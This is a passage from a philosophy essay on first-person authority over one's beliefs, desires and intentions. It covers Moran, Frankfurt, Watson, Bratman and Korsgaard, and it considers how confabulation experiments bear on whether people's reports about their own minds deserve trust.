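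The reply is adequate if the problem is where beliefs come from. Maya may have picked up from her mother the idea that phones spoil sleep, and still be ready to drop it if she reads a good study to the contrary. Her reasons then determine whether she keeps the belief, although they did not produce it. Moran himself mentions a worse problem. Sometimes a person deliberates, reaches a conclusion and announces it, but this is "so much rationalization" with little connection to what she actually believes. He treats such cases as familiar failures and insists that they can't be the general rule. He may be right, but his argument establishes only that people can settle what they believe by deliberating. It doesn't establish how often they do, which listeners who have read the confabulation experiments will want to know.

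A failure can be hard to recognise, as Moran's exchange with the philosopher and psychoanalyst Jonathan Lear suggests. Lear describes a patient, Mr. A, who finds betrayal everywhere. Unlike the analysand, Mr. A can avow his belief. He looks at the world, as transparency requires, and since life is ambiguous, he always finds reasons to think that people have betrayed him. Moran agrees that for such a patient, avowal can be part of the defence that keeps the truth out of reach. Someone who heard only Mr. A's reasons could easily think he had considered the matter carefully.

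Moya raises a different problem, that the theory may be circular. He starts from Moran's account of action, on which someone who is pumping water on purpose knows what she is doing by knowing her reasons for doing it, not by watching her hands. Moya applies this to belief. Maya would know that she believes there is a dog because she knows her reasons for believing it. But her reasons are largely other beliefs, such as that she heard barking. If she knows about those beliefs without deliberation, the theory has assumed the self-knowledge it was supposed to explain. If she knows about them through earlier deliberation, the same question arises about the reasons she used then, and so on without end.

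One reply is that Maya's reason is the barking itself, not her belief that there was barking. Moya answers that Maya can use the barking as a reason only if she believes it happened, so she must still know what she believes. This answer is not decisive, because Maya can reason from the barking without thinking about herself as someone who believes it happened. And Moran claims only that she may treat her conclusion as the answer to a question about her belief, not that she derives her self-knowledge from a list of her other beliefs.

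Moya's argument is stronger for beliefs that nobody reached by deliberating. Maya can say at once that she believes Canberra is the capital of Australia, though she has long forgotten why. Moya argues that Maya's ability to deliberate about the evidence doesn't explain how she knows what she believes before she has done so. Her answer is still transparent, because she thinks about Australia and not about herself, but it doesn't seem to involve making up her mind. Some self-knowledge may therefore have the outward-looking form that Evans described without depending on agency in the way that Moran's explanation requires.

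Moya suspects that Moran gives too large a role to decision and choice. He thinks people control their beliefs best when they set their will aside and let the facts determine what they believe. The two may disagree less than Moya supposes. In *Replies to Critics*, Moran (2007) says that making up one's mind normally takes no effort of will, and he readily counts a dancer who follows the music as exercising reason, because she is trying to get something right. He also concedes that not every attitude is open to deliberation in the same way, and that some may not be open to it at all, in which case the person has no first-person authority over them.

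### Desire

Many desires seem to belong in that last group. Moran had in mind only desires that depend on a person's judgement, such as the wish to change jobs, not thirst or exhaustion, which simply come over people. Someone who learns that the new job involves heavier lifting and more toxic air than the old one will probably stop wanting it, and if she doesn't, she may be baffled by herself. In such cases she can find out whether she wants the job by considering what is desirable about it.

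Webber (2016), in *Knowing One's Own Desires*, argues that this cannot be right on either of two readings of "desirable". If it means "good", the method gives wrong answers. A man may decide that it would be better to cycle to work and still want to drive, or judge that a day of old films would be a poor use of his time and want it anyway, and neither need mean that something is wrong with his mind. Moran himself noticed that a person can see what is worth wanting in a stick of gum or a trip to Geneva without wanting either. He also admits that someone may want a thing because it is trivial and disgusting, be ashamed of wanting it, and still acknowledge the desire as his own.

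If "desirable" means attractive to the person, the method gives better answers, but only because she already knows a good deal about her desires. To decide whether a new job attracts her, she has to know how much she minds a long commute. She can't have learned this by deliberating in the same way, because that deliberation would also depend on already knowing her desires. If she learned it by observing her own behaviour, anyone else who had watched her could work out what she wants just as well, and her authority would not be specifically first-personal.

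Webber suggests that desires show up in how things seem. To someone who wants to be at work on time, the alarm clock sounds like a demand to get up. To find out whether she wants a new job, she can think about the commute and notice whether it seems tedious. Here too she is attending to the world, and nobody else can do it for her. But she is noticing a desire she already has, not settling anything.

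His account fits Maya's evenings better than Moran's does. At eleven o'clock the phone looks inviting, and she knows from this that she wants to pick it up, whatever she thinks of the idea. She has some authority to report the desire, but only because she is well placed to notice it. She can't make the desire go away by concluding that there is nothing worth reading. Harry Frankfurt has written more than Moran on the further question of whether she identifies with such a desire or merely has it.

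### Intention

Intentions are more fully up to a person than desires or beliefs. If Maya wonders whether she intends to go to the cinema tonight, she asks herself whether to go, and once she decides, she has the intention. She can decide even when the reasons are evenly balanced. She has less freedom over her beliefs. Webber cites Jonathan Way's argument that evidence may permit a belief without requiring it. If so, a person can recognise that she has good reason to believe something and still suspend judgement, so she cannot always find out what she believes by assessing her reasons.

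Deciding to go to the cinema doesn't guarantee that she will go, and people often support their decisions by other means. Moran sees nothing wrong with this. A smoker who has decided to quit may also need patches. But Moran distinguishes this from using such means to produce an attitude in oneself. If Maya makes her screen grey to lose her taste for scrolling, she has to wait and see whether it works. Until then, she cannot say with first-person authority that she no longer cares for scrolling, though she can still say that she means to stop after an hour.

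Webber thinks that the problem with desire also affects intention. In his example, from Sartre's novel *The Age of Reason*, Daniel decides to drown his cats in the Seine to prove that he is not the sentimental man others take him for. At the water's edge he finds that he can't do it. He had considered the evidence about himself, but his interpretation left out how strongly he wanted to go on looking after the cats. Webber concludes that an intention is authoritative only if the person forms it with due regard to the desires he already has.

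This is partly right, since Daniel made a bad decision because he did not know himself. But he still had the intention while he was carrying the cats to the river, and if a passer-by had asked him what he was going to do, he could have answered truthfully. A friend who had seen him with the cats at home would have had good reason to doubt that he would go through with it, but hardly any to doubt that he meant to.

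## Which of a person's desires speak for her?

At eleven o'clock Maya wants to pick up her phone, and she also wants to be asleep by midnight. Both desires are hers in the sense that they occur in her. But if a friend asked what she really wanted, she would probably say sleep, and describe the pull of the phone as something she has to put up with. Philosophers say that a person identifies with some of her desires and is alienated from others, or that only some of them speak for her. The distinction matters for declarations because when Maya announces that she is cutting her phone use to an hour a day, she claims to be speaking for herself, not just reporting whichever desire is strongest at the time.

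### Three addicts

The best-known account of the difference is Harry Frankfurt's *Freedom of the Will and the Concept of a Person* (1971), which starts from the fact that people have desires about their own desires. A first-order desire is a desire to do or not do something, such as Maya's desire to scroll. A second-order desire is a desire to have, or not to have, some first-order desire. Many first-order desires never lead to action, so Frankfurt keeps the word "will" for a desire that moves a person all the way to action, or would do so if she acted. A person's will can therefore differ from her intention. If Maya fully intends to stop at ten but her desire to scroll is stronger, that desire is her will at five past ten.

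Someone can want to have a desire without wanting to act on it. Frankfurt imagines a doctor who treats drug addicts and thinks he could help them better if he knew what their craving was like. He wants to want the drug, but he doesn't want to take it and might sensibly make sure that he can't. His desire is second-order, but it isn't a second-order volition, which is a desire that a particular first-order desire be the one that moves a person to act. A man has a second-order volition if he wants his desire to concentrate on his work to win out over his other desires. Frankfurt thinks such volitions are essential to being a person. He calls a creature that has first-order desires but no second-order volitions a wanton. Animals and very young children are wantons, and adults can be wanton about some of their desires.

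Frankfurt then describes three addicts with the same physical addiction, none of whom can resist the drug. The unwilling addict hates being addicted and tries everything he can think of to stop. He wants both to take the drug and to abstain, but he also wants the desire to abstain to be his will, which is a second-order volition. According to Frankfurt, by forming this volition the addict makes that desire "more truly his own" and withdraws from the craving. He can then meaningfully say that he takes the drug against his will and that the force behind it is not his own, even though the craving is literally one of his desires.

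The wanton addict may have the same two conflicting desires, but he doesn't care which one he acts on, so neither outcome is a victory or a defeat for him. He may reason cleverly about where to find the drug and how to pay for it, but he never considers whether he wants to have the will that he has.

Frankfurt's willing addict is delighted with his addiction and would try to revive his craving if it began to fade. The craving would move him whether he liked it or not, so Frankfurt says his will is not free. But it also moves him because he wants it to, so he takes the drug freely and may be morally responsible for taking it.

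For Frankfurt, a person may form a second-order volition on any basis, moral or not, and may be capricious or irresponsible in forming it. She doesn't have to deliberate, or struggle to live up to it. Some people want to be kind, and are, without giving it any thought. Someone can therefore have a second-order volition that she has never put into words.

### Watson's objection

In *Free Agency* (1975), Gary Watson asks what gives a second-order volition "any special relation to 'oneself'". It is itself a desire, so it only adds another desire to the conflict. Suppose the unwilling addict hates his craving only because his father drilled a horror of drugs into him, and he has come to hate that horror too. He then identifies with his second-order volition no more than with his craving. If he needs a third-order desire to settle whether the second-order one is really his, he will need a fourth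 to settle the same question about the third, with no obvious place to stop. But if a second-order desire can speak for him when he doesn't identify with it, it is hard to see why a first-order desire couldn't.

Frankfurt had foreseen the regress. He wrote in 1971 that common sense and "a saving fatigue" keep people from forming desires of ever higher orders, but that a person can also stop by making a decisive commitment. If a man wants without reservation to act from his desire to work, and is asked whether he wants to want this, he can answer that the question does not arise, because his commitment "resounds" through all the higher orders. Watson thinks this reply is either lame or damaging to the theory. If committing oneself just means refusing to go on, stopping there is arbitrary. If it means something more, then the commitment, rather than the hierarchy of desires, makes the desire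 the man's own. A person can also commit herself directly to a course of action, without thinking about her desires.

In Watson's view, people usually ask what is most worth doing, not which of their desires they want to be effective. Once they have decided, they naturally want the corresponding desire to be effective. This resembles the transparency that Moran finds in belief, since people answer by considering their options rather than themselves.

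The desires that speak for a person are then those that reflect what she values. People can want things they do not value at all. In Watson's example, a squash player who is losing badly wants to smash his opponent in the face with his racquet, although he sees no value in doing so. A desire can also be stronger than the value of its object warrants, as when Maya thinks that ten minutes of scrolling would be worth having but wants two hours. Watson defines a person's values, roughly, as the principles and ends that she would say, when calm and not deceiving herself, define a good, fulfilling and defensible life. She can reject any of them, but only from the standpoint of others that she keeps. If she rejected them all at once, she would have no standpoint from which to judge anything, so the questioning ends without an arbitrary refusal to continue it.

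Watson can also explain why a desire that someone wants to be rid of is not always the alien one. Pomona College's course notes on Frankfurt give the example of a person who would be freer acting on such a desire than acting on her wish to be rid of it. Watson describes people with a puritan upbringing who still feel inhibited about sex but judge in favour of their sexual desires. Someone who grew up thinking that divorce is wicked may keep her aversion to it, and go on calling it "wicked", even when she no longer sees any justification for staying married. On Watson's theory, the inhibition and the aversion do not speak for these people.

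Yet people sometimes do what they don't think best and don't feel estranged from it. Maya might judge that an early night would be better, but stay up talking to a friend with no inner conflict. Watson later gave up his 1975 account.

### Frankfurt's later answers

Frankfurt admitted in a later essay, *Identification and Wholeheartedness*, that his talk of decisive commitment had been "terribly obscure", as Peeters (2016) recounts in *Frankfurt on Identification and Satisfaction*. He compared questioning one's desires to checking a sum, to try to show that stopping need not be arbitrary. Someone who has added up a column of figures can keep rechecking the total, and no rule of arithmetic determines when she should stop. She might stop because she is bored, but if her results agree and she has no reason to expect a different one, she can stop because another check would be pointless. Similarly,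 a person can stop questioning her desires when she has no conflict or doubt left to resolve.

Holton (2009), in *Identification*, doubts that the comparison fits the hard cases. The unwilling addict has conflicting desires and has to side with one of them, whereas someone unsure of an answer does not. Frankfurt says that he does so by a decision that makes one desire fully his own and the other an "outlaw". Scanlon (2002), in *Reasons and Passions*, points out how much this differs from ordinary competition between desires. If Maya wants to see two films and picks one, she still wants to see the other and may go tomorrow. An outlawed desire has no place at all among the person's priorities. It may persist, but it now conflicts with the person herself, not just with another of her desires.

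Frankfurt calls a person wholehearted when she sides with a desire without reservation. Holton objects that a person can't be sure of becoming wholehearted by making decisions. She might decisively side with one desire over a second, the second over a third, and the third over the first.

Peeters describes a more basic complaint from the philosopher David Velleman. Freud's patient the Rat Man loved and hated his father, but repressed the hatred. Velleman thinks the man fell ill because he tried to dissociate himself from one of his emotions, which is what Frankfurt seems to recommend. Frankfurt replied that repressing a desire makes it unconscious, whereas a person can disown a desire and remain fully aware of it. This reply is fair, but it leaves unclear how a person can distinguish a desire she has honestly disowned from one she merely prefers not to think about.

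In *The Faintest Passion*, Frankfurt stopped relying on decisions because he had come to think that nobody can get rid of ambivalence by an act of will. He now held that a person identifies with a desire when she has a higher-order desire in its favour and is satisfied with that higher-order desire. He defines satisfaction as a state of the whole mind that consists only in the absence of any tendency to change the mind's condition. The regress does not start, because satisfaction is not a further desire or judgement that she would have to endorse in turn.

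This condition may be too easy to meet. The philosopher Michael Bratman pointed out that someone may have no tendency to change because she is exhausted or depressed. And if a lack of resistance can make a second-order desire a person's own, perhaps it can do the same for a first-order desire, which would make the higher order unnecessary.

In the lectures *Taking Ourselves Seriously and Getting It Right*, Frankfurt (2004) comes close to accepting this second point. He treats identification as the default. People generally accept their thoughts and feelings as their own without noticing that they do, and only the exceptions stand out. In his most extreme example, he imagines suddenly finding in himself a desire to kill his beloved son. The desire is real, but he would recoil from it completely, and he denies that it would give him even a weak reason to act on it.

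A person can accept a desire without approving of it. According to the lectures, she may consent to her attitudes with approval or in "weary resignation", and Holton reports that Frankfurt had already made this point in a reply to Watson. *Desires and Beliefs* (2014) notes Frankfurt's related claim that the idea of a desire of one's own cannot explain what it is to value something. Maya may accept that she enjoys gossip about people she will never meet, and not regard the desire as foreign to her, without thinking any better of gossip. She stands behind the desire only in the sense that she admits it is hers.

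A desire's history does not settle whether it is the person's own, either. Aristotle held that people are partly responsible for their characters because they helped to form them. Frankfurt thinks people take responsibility for a trait by accepting it now, whether or not they caused it. Scanlon reaches a similar conclusion about a man whose brain is stimulated by a neuroscientist. If the stimulation makes the man hate certain people only for a moment, the episode reveals nothing about him, since anyone would react the same way. But if it makes him angry from then on whenever things go well for them, Scanlon thinks he has become a worse person, just as he would have if a bitter disappointment had caused the change.

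### Policies and practical identities

Bratman gives policies the role that Frankfurt gave to higher-order desires. A policy is a general intention that a person applies on many occasions, and the relevant ones are about what to treat as a reason when deciding what to do. His examples include a policy of supporting one's own concern for honesty in writing and a policy of trying to be less impatient with other people. If Maya has a policy of not treating boredom as a reason to pick up her phone, she may still be bored and want the phone, but her boredom no longer counts in favour of scrolling when she thinks about how to spend the evening.

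To explain why a policy speaks for a person when a passing desire does not, Bratman draws on a tradition that goes back to John Locke. In this tradition, a person continues to exist over time because of psychological connections, such as remembering what she did and carrying out what she intended. Policies help to create these connections. Because Maya has a policy, she acts on Thursday as she decided on Monday, and on Monday she can anticipate how she will reason on Thursday. Her policy speaks for her because it helps to make her life the life of one person. Bratman calls this the policy's "agential authority". He means the standing of an attitude within a person's mind, not the person's standing to settle what she thinks.

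But a policy can give a person's life continuity and still seem alien to her. A woman might have had a policy for years of giving way to her friends in every argument. This policy accounts for a good deal of the continuity in her life, yet she may feel that it condemns her to friendships in which people take advantage of her. Bratman borrows the idea of satisfaction from Frankfurt and adds the condition that none of her other policies challenges this one. That condition rules out her policy only if she has adopted an opposing one. If she merely suffers from the old policy, he seems to have to say that it speaks for her.

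Christine Korsgaard demands more than acceptance or continuity. In *The Sources of Normativity* (1996), she starts from the fact that people can step back from an impulse and ask whether to act on it. However strong the impulse is, it gives a person a reason to act only if she can endorse acting on it when she reflects. Whether she can depends on what Korsgaard calls her practical identity, a description under which she values herself and finds her life worth living, such as being a mother, a doctor or somebody's friend.

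In an example that Scanlon uses for another purpose, a teacher wants to keep a pupil out of the leading role in the school play because her father, a rival he hates, would enjoy seeing her in it. The father's pleasure keeps striking the teacher as a reason to deny her the part, although he judges that it is not a good one. Korsgaard could explain this judgement by the teacher's practical identity, since someone who values himself as a teacher can't consistently cast a play to spite a parent.

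The teacher could then ask why he should care about being a teacher, and he might even leave the profession. Korsgaard accepts that most practical identities are optional in this way. She argues that the questions end with his identity as a human being, a creature that needs reasons to act, because nobody can value anything else without valuing that. Philosophers dispute this claim, but her account of the teacher's judgement does not depend on it if Watson is right that people always question some of their commitments from the standpoint of other commitments.

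Frankfurt denies that the motives that matter most have to pass any such test. He says that children are valuable to their parents because their parents love them, and that this love doesn't usually come from noticing that the children are exceptionally valuable. On his view, love is involuntary and gives people reasons without being based on any. Korsgaard can accept that a mother needs no reason before she loves her child, but she holds that this love has authority over what the mother does only if the mother can endorse it on reflection.

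### The unwilling addict again

On each of these theories, the craving does not speak for the unwilling addict, but the theories differ on why it doesn't and on what changes in him would make it do so.

| Theory | Why the craving does not speak for him | What would change the verdict |
|---|---|---|
| Frankfurt, 1971 | He wants the desire to abstain to be his will | He comes to want the craving to win |
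| Watson, 1975 | He values abstaining more than taking the drug | He comes to think that the drug is worth what it costs him |
| Frankfurt, 2004 | He rejects the craving | He accepts it as his own, perhaps in resignation |
| Bratman | He has a policy of not treating the craving as a reason | He adopts a policy of treating it as one |
| Korsgaard | He can't endorse acting on it as, say, a father | He values himself only in ways that permit it |

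Suppose the addict stops struggling after twenty years of failed attempts to quit. He still thinks the drug is ruining his life, but he no longer sees the craving as foreign to him. "That's who I am," he says. On Watson's theory, he still opposes the drug because it conflicts with his values. On Frankfurt's later theory, his resignation may have made the craving his own. But Frankfurt also says that people submit to addictions only unwillingly, whereas a lover endorses the demands of love, even though they may be just as irresistible. So Frankfurt could reply that the man has stopped fighting the craving without accepting it, which is also consistent with his saying "That's who I am."

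Suppose an addict woke up this morning disgusted with himself and, for the first time, wants his desire to abstain to overcome his craving. He has a second-order volition, which was enough for Frankfurt in 1971 to say that the desire to abstain speaks for him. Bratman looks for a policy that connects this morning with next week, and the addict may not have formed one yet. On Korsgaard's theory, it depends on why he rejects the craving. If he thinks that a father can't live like this, he is rejecting it on the basis of his practical identity, but if he is merely in a bad mood, he isn't.

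Scanlon points out that Frankfurt's description also leaves open what the craving is like. It may be a brute urge that overpowers the addict although he sees no reason to give in to it. Or the pleasure and relief may keep striking him as reasons to take the drug, although he judges that they are not good ones. Scanlon had always pictured the addict in the second way, and he thinks such cases are much more common. He also thinks others can learn something about a person from what strikes him as a reason, even if he rejects it. If so, the unwilling addict's rejection of his craving counts in his favour but does not make the craving as foreign to him as a muscle spasm.

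### From standing behind a motive to saying so

Suppose that one of these theories is correct, that the unwilling addict's desire to abstain does speak for him, and that he tells his sister, "I want to be clean." The theory explains what makes his statement true, but not why his sister should believe it. For that she needs a further premise, roughly that people who sincerely say which motives they stand behind are usually right. This premise is easy to overlook because philosophers' examples stipulate the addict's state of mind. Frankfurt tells his readers that the man hates his addiction, whereas the sister has to judge from what he says and does.

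Frankfurt does not supply this premise, and much of what he says counts against a strong version of it. He notes in the 1971 essay that a person can want something while believing that she does not want it. A footnote extends this to desires about desires, and he adds that people have as much opportunity to deceive themselves about these as about first-order desires. He is blunter in the 2004 lectures, where he says that people find it hard to know what they care about or love, and that "we often get ourselves wrong". He describes the will as no less real than anything outside the person, so the truth about it doesn't depend on what she thinks it is or wishes it were.

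His account of caring shows how such a mistake could happen. Someone who wants to flick a crumb off the table, but wouldn't mind if the desire vanished, doesn't care about flicking it. Caring about something involves wanting to go on wanting it, and seeing it as a lapse if the desire fades through neglect. Suppose Maya says in June that she cares about learning Italian. If her interest fades over the summer and she feels only relief, that is some evidence that she never cared about it, even if she was sincere. The evidence isn't conclusive, because she may have cared in June and then stopped.

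Frankfurt's revisions made such mistakes easier. On his view that a person makes a desire her own by deciding in its favour, she could announce the decision as she made it. But as Holton notes, Frankfurt allowed that it may not be obvious whether a decision meant to be wholehearted really is. Frankfurt later replaced decisions with satisfaction. She could then be wrong in more ways, because she would have to know that nothing in her tends towards change, and a tendency she doesn't notice in the morning may appear at night.

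Watson defines a person's values partly by what she would articulate in a cool moment free of self-deception, but a listener may have no way of knowing whether she is in one. He warns that a strong desire can temporarily affect what someone is inclined to "think or say" is worthwhile. He also lets her conduct count against her words. If a supposed value never inclined her to do anything, even when the occasion arose, that would be evidence that she did not hold it.

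A person's word about what she stands behind might deserve trust because people are good at detecting this in themselves. Her word would then have evidential authority, which experiments could in principle measure. The confabulation experiments did not check anyone's endorsements, so they leave this version of the premise without much support but don't refute it.

Or her word might deserve trust because she settles the matter as she speaks. If Maya considers whether boredom is a good reason to pick up her phone, decides it is not, and says so, she is adopting a policy rather than searching her mind for one she might overlook or misdescribe. This is agential authority, and it fits Bratman's policies, Korsgaard's reflective endorsement and Frankfurt's theory of decisions fairly well. It does not give her everything Bratman requires, since a policy she has just adopted has not yet organised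 anything. It fits Frankfurt's later theory badly, because nobody can start or stop loving something by deciding to.

A man who says "From now on my family comes first" can make it true as a statement of policy by adopting the policy. If he adds "My family matters more to me than my work", and he is describing what he cares about, he may be wrong when he says it. The two statements may therefore call for different kinds of trust.

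A husband in one of Scanlon's examples has no doubt that his wife's feelings are important to him, but they don't come to mind when he is making plans with other people. He knows this, so he stops to consider her before he agrees to anything. If he told her, "Your feelings matter to me," he would be telling the truth about his considered judgement, and his habit would support what he said. She might still wish he didn't need the habit, and she could learn that he does by watching him make plans.

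## Does misreporting causes cost a person her authority?

The shoppers who praised the weave of identical stockings were wrong about why they had chosen them. It doesn't obviously follow that they would have been wrong to add "and this is the pair I like best" or "I'll buy these again." Sceptics about self-knowledge think the experiments cast doubt on such statements too. Some argue that the shoppers could not be certain of anything they said about their choices, others that the shoppers made up their opinions of the stockings along with their reasons.

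### Certainty

The philosopher Scaife published an argument of the first sort in 2014. *Does Confabulation Pose a Threat to First-Person Authority?* (De Bruin and Strijbos, 2019) sets it out in steps, roughly as follows.

Premise 1: People sometimes give inaccurate accounts of their own decision-making.

Premise 2: From the first-person perspective, they cannot reliably tell these accounts from accurate ones.

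Conclusion: A person who has only first-person evidence can never be certain that her self-knowledge is accurate.

Scaife's argument requires only that people are sometimes wrong, because someone who can't tell her good explanations from her bad ones has some reason to doubt them all. The argument therefore depends heavily on premise 2. Fiala and Nichols objected that people are less confident when they confabulate than when they describe themselves correctly. Scaife's reply relies on choice blindness experiments, in which Johansson and colleagues checked people's explanations for pauses, laughter, slow responses and other signs of doubt, and found no evidence that people were less confident when they confabulated.

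One might also reply that people can't be certain they aren't brains in vats either, and they sensibly ignore this. Scaife points out that there is no evidence that anyone is a brain in a vat, but a good deal that people confabulate. This makes the doubt about confabulation realistic, though not necessarily large. A shopkeeper who can't recognise forged banknotes can never be certain that the one in his hand is real. He should keep accepting notes if one in ten thousand is forged, but stop if one in three is. Scaife's premises don't establish which of these situations is closer to Maya's when she explains her scrolling.

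The experiments may also make inaccurate accounts look more common than they are. In *On Self-Knowledge of Motives*, Hubacher Haerle attributes this to "the myth of the one true motive", the assumption that each action has a single real cause. If a shopper's choice depended on both the position of the stockings and how nice they looked, then "I picked them because they looked the nicest" is incomplete but not false. Hubacher Haerle concludes that knowing one's motives is difficult but possible. He shows that the data allow this reading, but they don't establish it, and a shopper who named a real influence by luck would still not know her motive.

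The argument so far concerns self-knowledge, which de Bruin and Strijbos distinguish from first-person authority. A sceptic has to add a premise to show that people lack this authority.

Premise 3: A person's word about her own mind has special standing only if she can be certain, on first-person evidence alone, that it is accurate.

This premise treats authority as evidential and sets a standard that nobody applies to other sources of evidence. People trust a friend's memory of a dinner without expecting her to rule out every mistake by introspection. The sceptic could ask for reliability instead of certainty, but he would then have to show how often people are wrong, which Scaife designed the argument to avoid. How often they are wrong probably depends on what they are asked, since the people who chose homes to rent reported their priorities better than their methods.

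To challenge agential authority, the sceptic would need a different premise, that a person can settle what she intends only if she can tell how she made her earlier decisions. Maya can't tell whether stress kept her scrolling last night, but it is hard to see why that should prevent her from deciding to limit herself to an hour a day.

### Invented opinions

A defender of first-person authority might therefore concede that people can be wrong about the causes of their choices, but maintain that they have authority over their attitudes. Perhaps the shopper doesn't know why she picked her pair, but she does know that she finds it softer. The philosopher Peter Carruthers thinks the shoppers were wrong about their attitudes too. In a passage that de Bruin and Strijbos quote, he writes that they were "also confabulating and attributing to themselves a judgment". The pairs were identical, and on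 his view the shopper may never have judged hers to be softer, but only inferred that she had from seeing herself pick it, as an onlooker might.

*Knowledge of our own thoughts is just as interpretive* (Carruthers 2011) summarises the theory behind this claim. According to this theory, people use the same mental faculty to work out what they themselves believe, want or have decided as they use for other people. The faculty has no direct access to these attitudes, so it has to interpret what a person can perceive, which in her own case includes her inner speech and mental images. When Maya hears herself think, "An hour a day, then," she interprets the sentence as a decision, much as her flatmate would if she said it aloud. She rarely notices that she is interpreting, because the faculty relies on the simplifying assumption that anyone who thinks she is in a certain state of mind is in it.

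Carruthers draws much of his evidence from experiments in which students write essays against their own opinions. Suppose the students strongly oppose a rise in tuition fees, and the experimenters ask them to argue for one. The experimenters make one group feel that they have little choice, for instance by emphasising that they have already agreed to take part. The other group signs a statement that they are writing the essay freely. Afterwards, those who felt they had little choice report the same opinion as before. Those who felt free report only weak opposition, or even support for the rise, although their essays typically argue the case no better than the other group's.

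Carruthers thinks the second group feel bad about having freely done something harmful. When they see the questionnaire, they try out answers in their heads and choose the one that feels right, which is that they don't much mind the rise. Saying so makes what they did seem less bad. If the experimenters first ask how important the issue is, students say it matters little, though they rated it very important a few weeks earlier. They then report opposing the rise as much as ever. They seem to use whichever question comes first to make themselves feel better.

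He denies that these students have changed their minds. Their reported opinions shift only if they get a chance to express an opinion, and he sees no plausible way for a question about a belief to produce a new belief. He also doesn't think they are lying, because they ought to feel worse if they knew they were. He concludes that they still oppose the rise and sincerely report that they don't.

Moran's theory offers the kind of mechanism that Carruthers says is missing. A student asked what she believes about fees may think about them and make up her mind on the spot. But this does little to restore her authority. Moran requires that a person's reasons determine what she believes, and the wish to feel better about an essay is not a reason to think that fees should go up. If Carruthers is right, the students' avowals are false. If the students did change their minds, their avowals are true,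 but they formed the beliefs in a way that Moran would regard as a failure. An experimenter might find out whether the students had changed their minds by offering them a petition against the rise a month later.

The argument also depends on the difference between the two groups, which Carruthers described in 2011 as generally robust. If the students who felt they had little choice changed their answers just as much as the others, both groups might have been persuaded by their own essays.

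Carruthers still accepts that people's reports of their attitudes are generally reliable. He denies only that people form them in a special way that gives them more authority than other people's judgements. A commentator on his essay replies that evidence of people's mistakes about themselves doesn't show that they make as many as they do about others. The participants who chose homes and films were indeed more accurate than the observers. Carruthers could answer that the participants had more evidence to interpret, including their inner speech. On either view, listeners would have good reason to take a participant's word over an observer's.

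The same commentator asks how someone could learn to interpret her inner speech correctly. If "fees should not go up" runs through a student's mind, she can infer what she believes from it only if she usually believes what she says to herself. To check that, she would apparently have needed some other access to her beliefs. The commentator thinks Carruthers may mean something less demanding by "interpretation" than this kind of inference. If the shortcut is part of how the faculty works, the student may never have had to check.

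Carruthers poses a greater threat to agential authority, because he also concludes that conscious agency does not exist. If Maya's "An hour a day, then" is only evidence that she has decided something, she does not settle the matter by thinking it. In McGeer's comparison of self-knowledge to driving, the driver would be another passenger. But the essay experiments are weak evidence for Carruthers's conclusion, because the students were reporting opinions, not committing themselves to do anything. Even if Maya learns what she has decided by interpreting her own words, she commits herself when she says them to her friends at breakfast. They can hold her to an hour a day without knowing whether the decision was conscious.

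### Sylvia and Roberto

In *Stranger than Fiction*, Bortolotti (2017) defends the position that Carruthers attacks. She imagines people who choose the right-hand pair of stockings and all say they chose it because it was the brightest. Sylvia did choose it because it looked brightest to her, so she is wrong about the stockings but right about her reason. Roberto chose it because of its position, and came to believe it was the brightest only when he had to explain himself. Swati also chose it because of its position, but she thinks the experimenter is asking her to justify her choice, and mentions brightness because it is generally a good reason to choose stockings.

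Roberto, Bortolotti's example of someone who confabulates, knows which pair of stockings he chose, reports his choice sincerely and endorses it. Bortolotti concludes that he hasn't failed to know his own mind. She thinks it would be implausibly demanding to require him to know about processes that researchers can discover only through systematic study. He also doesn't have to behave consistently afterwards. If he ignores brightness the next time he buys stockings, this may only show that he had no settled taste in them.

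De Bruin and Strijbos object that nobody can tell Roberto and Sylvia apart. They differ in whether the belief about brightness came before or after the choice. An experimenter could ask them, but the experiments have cast doubt on this sort of answer. If Roberto's word can't establish what he believed when he chose, it is not clear how Bortolotti can rely on his sincerity to establish that he endorses the choice.

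The objection succeeds about the past. But as Bortolotti describes him, Roberto, like Sylvia, believes that his pair is the brightest by the time he has answered. If he says, "I think this pair is the brightest," he is right about what he thinks. He is wrong only if he adds that he thought so when he chose it. We can therefore know what each of them believes now without telling them apart, unless Roberto is like the students in Carruthers's account and doesn't hold the belief he expresses. Carruthers makes a strong case that the shoppers invented their earlier judgements, but he needs a further argument to show that they were wrong about their present ones.

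Even so, Bortolotti's reply protects less of a person's authority than it seems to. Everybody at the table saw which pair Roberto picked, so he needs no special authority to say which it was. Onlookers can't see whether he prefers that pair, and would still choose it if someone rearranged the table. Bortolotti assumes he has a preference when she calls his choice "genuinely endorsed", but he may have had none until the experimenter asked him to choose.

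In *The Epistemic Benefits of Reason Giving*, Bortolotti allows that a person can come to endorse an attitude after she has acquired it. She calls someone the author of an attitude if she forms it, or defends it, for what she takes to be her best reasons. Authorship gives her agential authority over the attitude, but it doesn't guarantee that the attitude is rational or stable, or that she knows what caused it. Bortolotti thinks Moran pays too little attention to attitudes that a person acquires without reasoning and only later finds reasons for. Finding reasons afterwards can hide the fact that she had none, but it can also give her control over an attitude she did not reason her way into.

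Suppose the experimenter tells Roberto about the position effect. He looks at the stockings again, admits they are all the same, and says he'll take the right-hand pair anyway because he has to take one. He now speaks with authority about what he wants, and his reason will still hold if he examines the stockings again. If he instead insists that his pair is brighter, he is still confabulating.

Wilson and colleagues reported that when people analysed why they felt as they did, the attitudes they then described were a poorer guide to their behaviour. Bortolotti attributes such results to ordinary bad reasoning and denies that they count against giving reasons in general. She may be right, but a listener who wants to know what a person will do still has to consider whether that person reasoned well. He can't assume that people know their own attitudes better because they have thought about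 them.

### An obligation to know one's reasons

When asked why they had chosen their stockings, the shoppers could have said they didn't know. Hirstein suggests that people confabulate to avoid admitting ignorance, and other writers add that admitting it would be embarrassing. Keeling (2018), in *Confabulation and rational obligations for self-knowledge*, points out that people also confabulate without an audience. In studies by Wilson and colleagues, people made up reasons for their attitudes even though the researchers had told them nobody would read what they wrote.

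Keeling's explanation is that people want to have met a rational obligation to know the reasons for which they hold their attitudes, and to explain those attitudes by giving the reasons. If Maya believes that it will rain tomorrow, she should be able to say that the forecast predicts it. It would be odd if she said only that she tends to trust authority figures, even if that were also true. Someone who prefers an expensive yogurt should be able to say something about its flavour. If she said instead that the advertising made it look sophisticated and she wants to be sophisticated, her friends would think something was wrong with her preference. The obligation has exceptions. Nobody needs a reason for a craving, or has to remember where she learned the capital of a country.

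On this account, a shopper who had no reason for her choice wanted to have one, so she gave too much weight to the fact that softness is a plausible reason for preferring stockings, and too little to the fact that all the pairs looked alike. Her wish explains why she offered a reason and not some other cause, such as a habit of reaching to the right.

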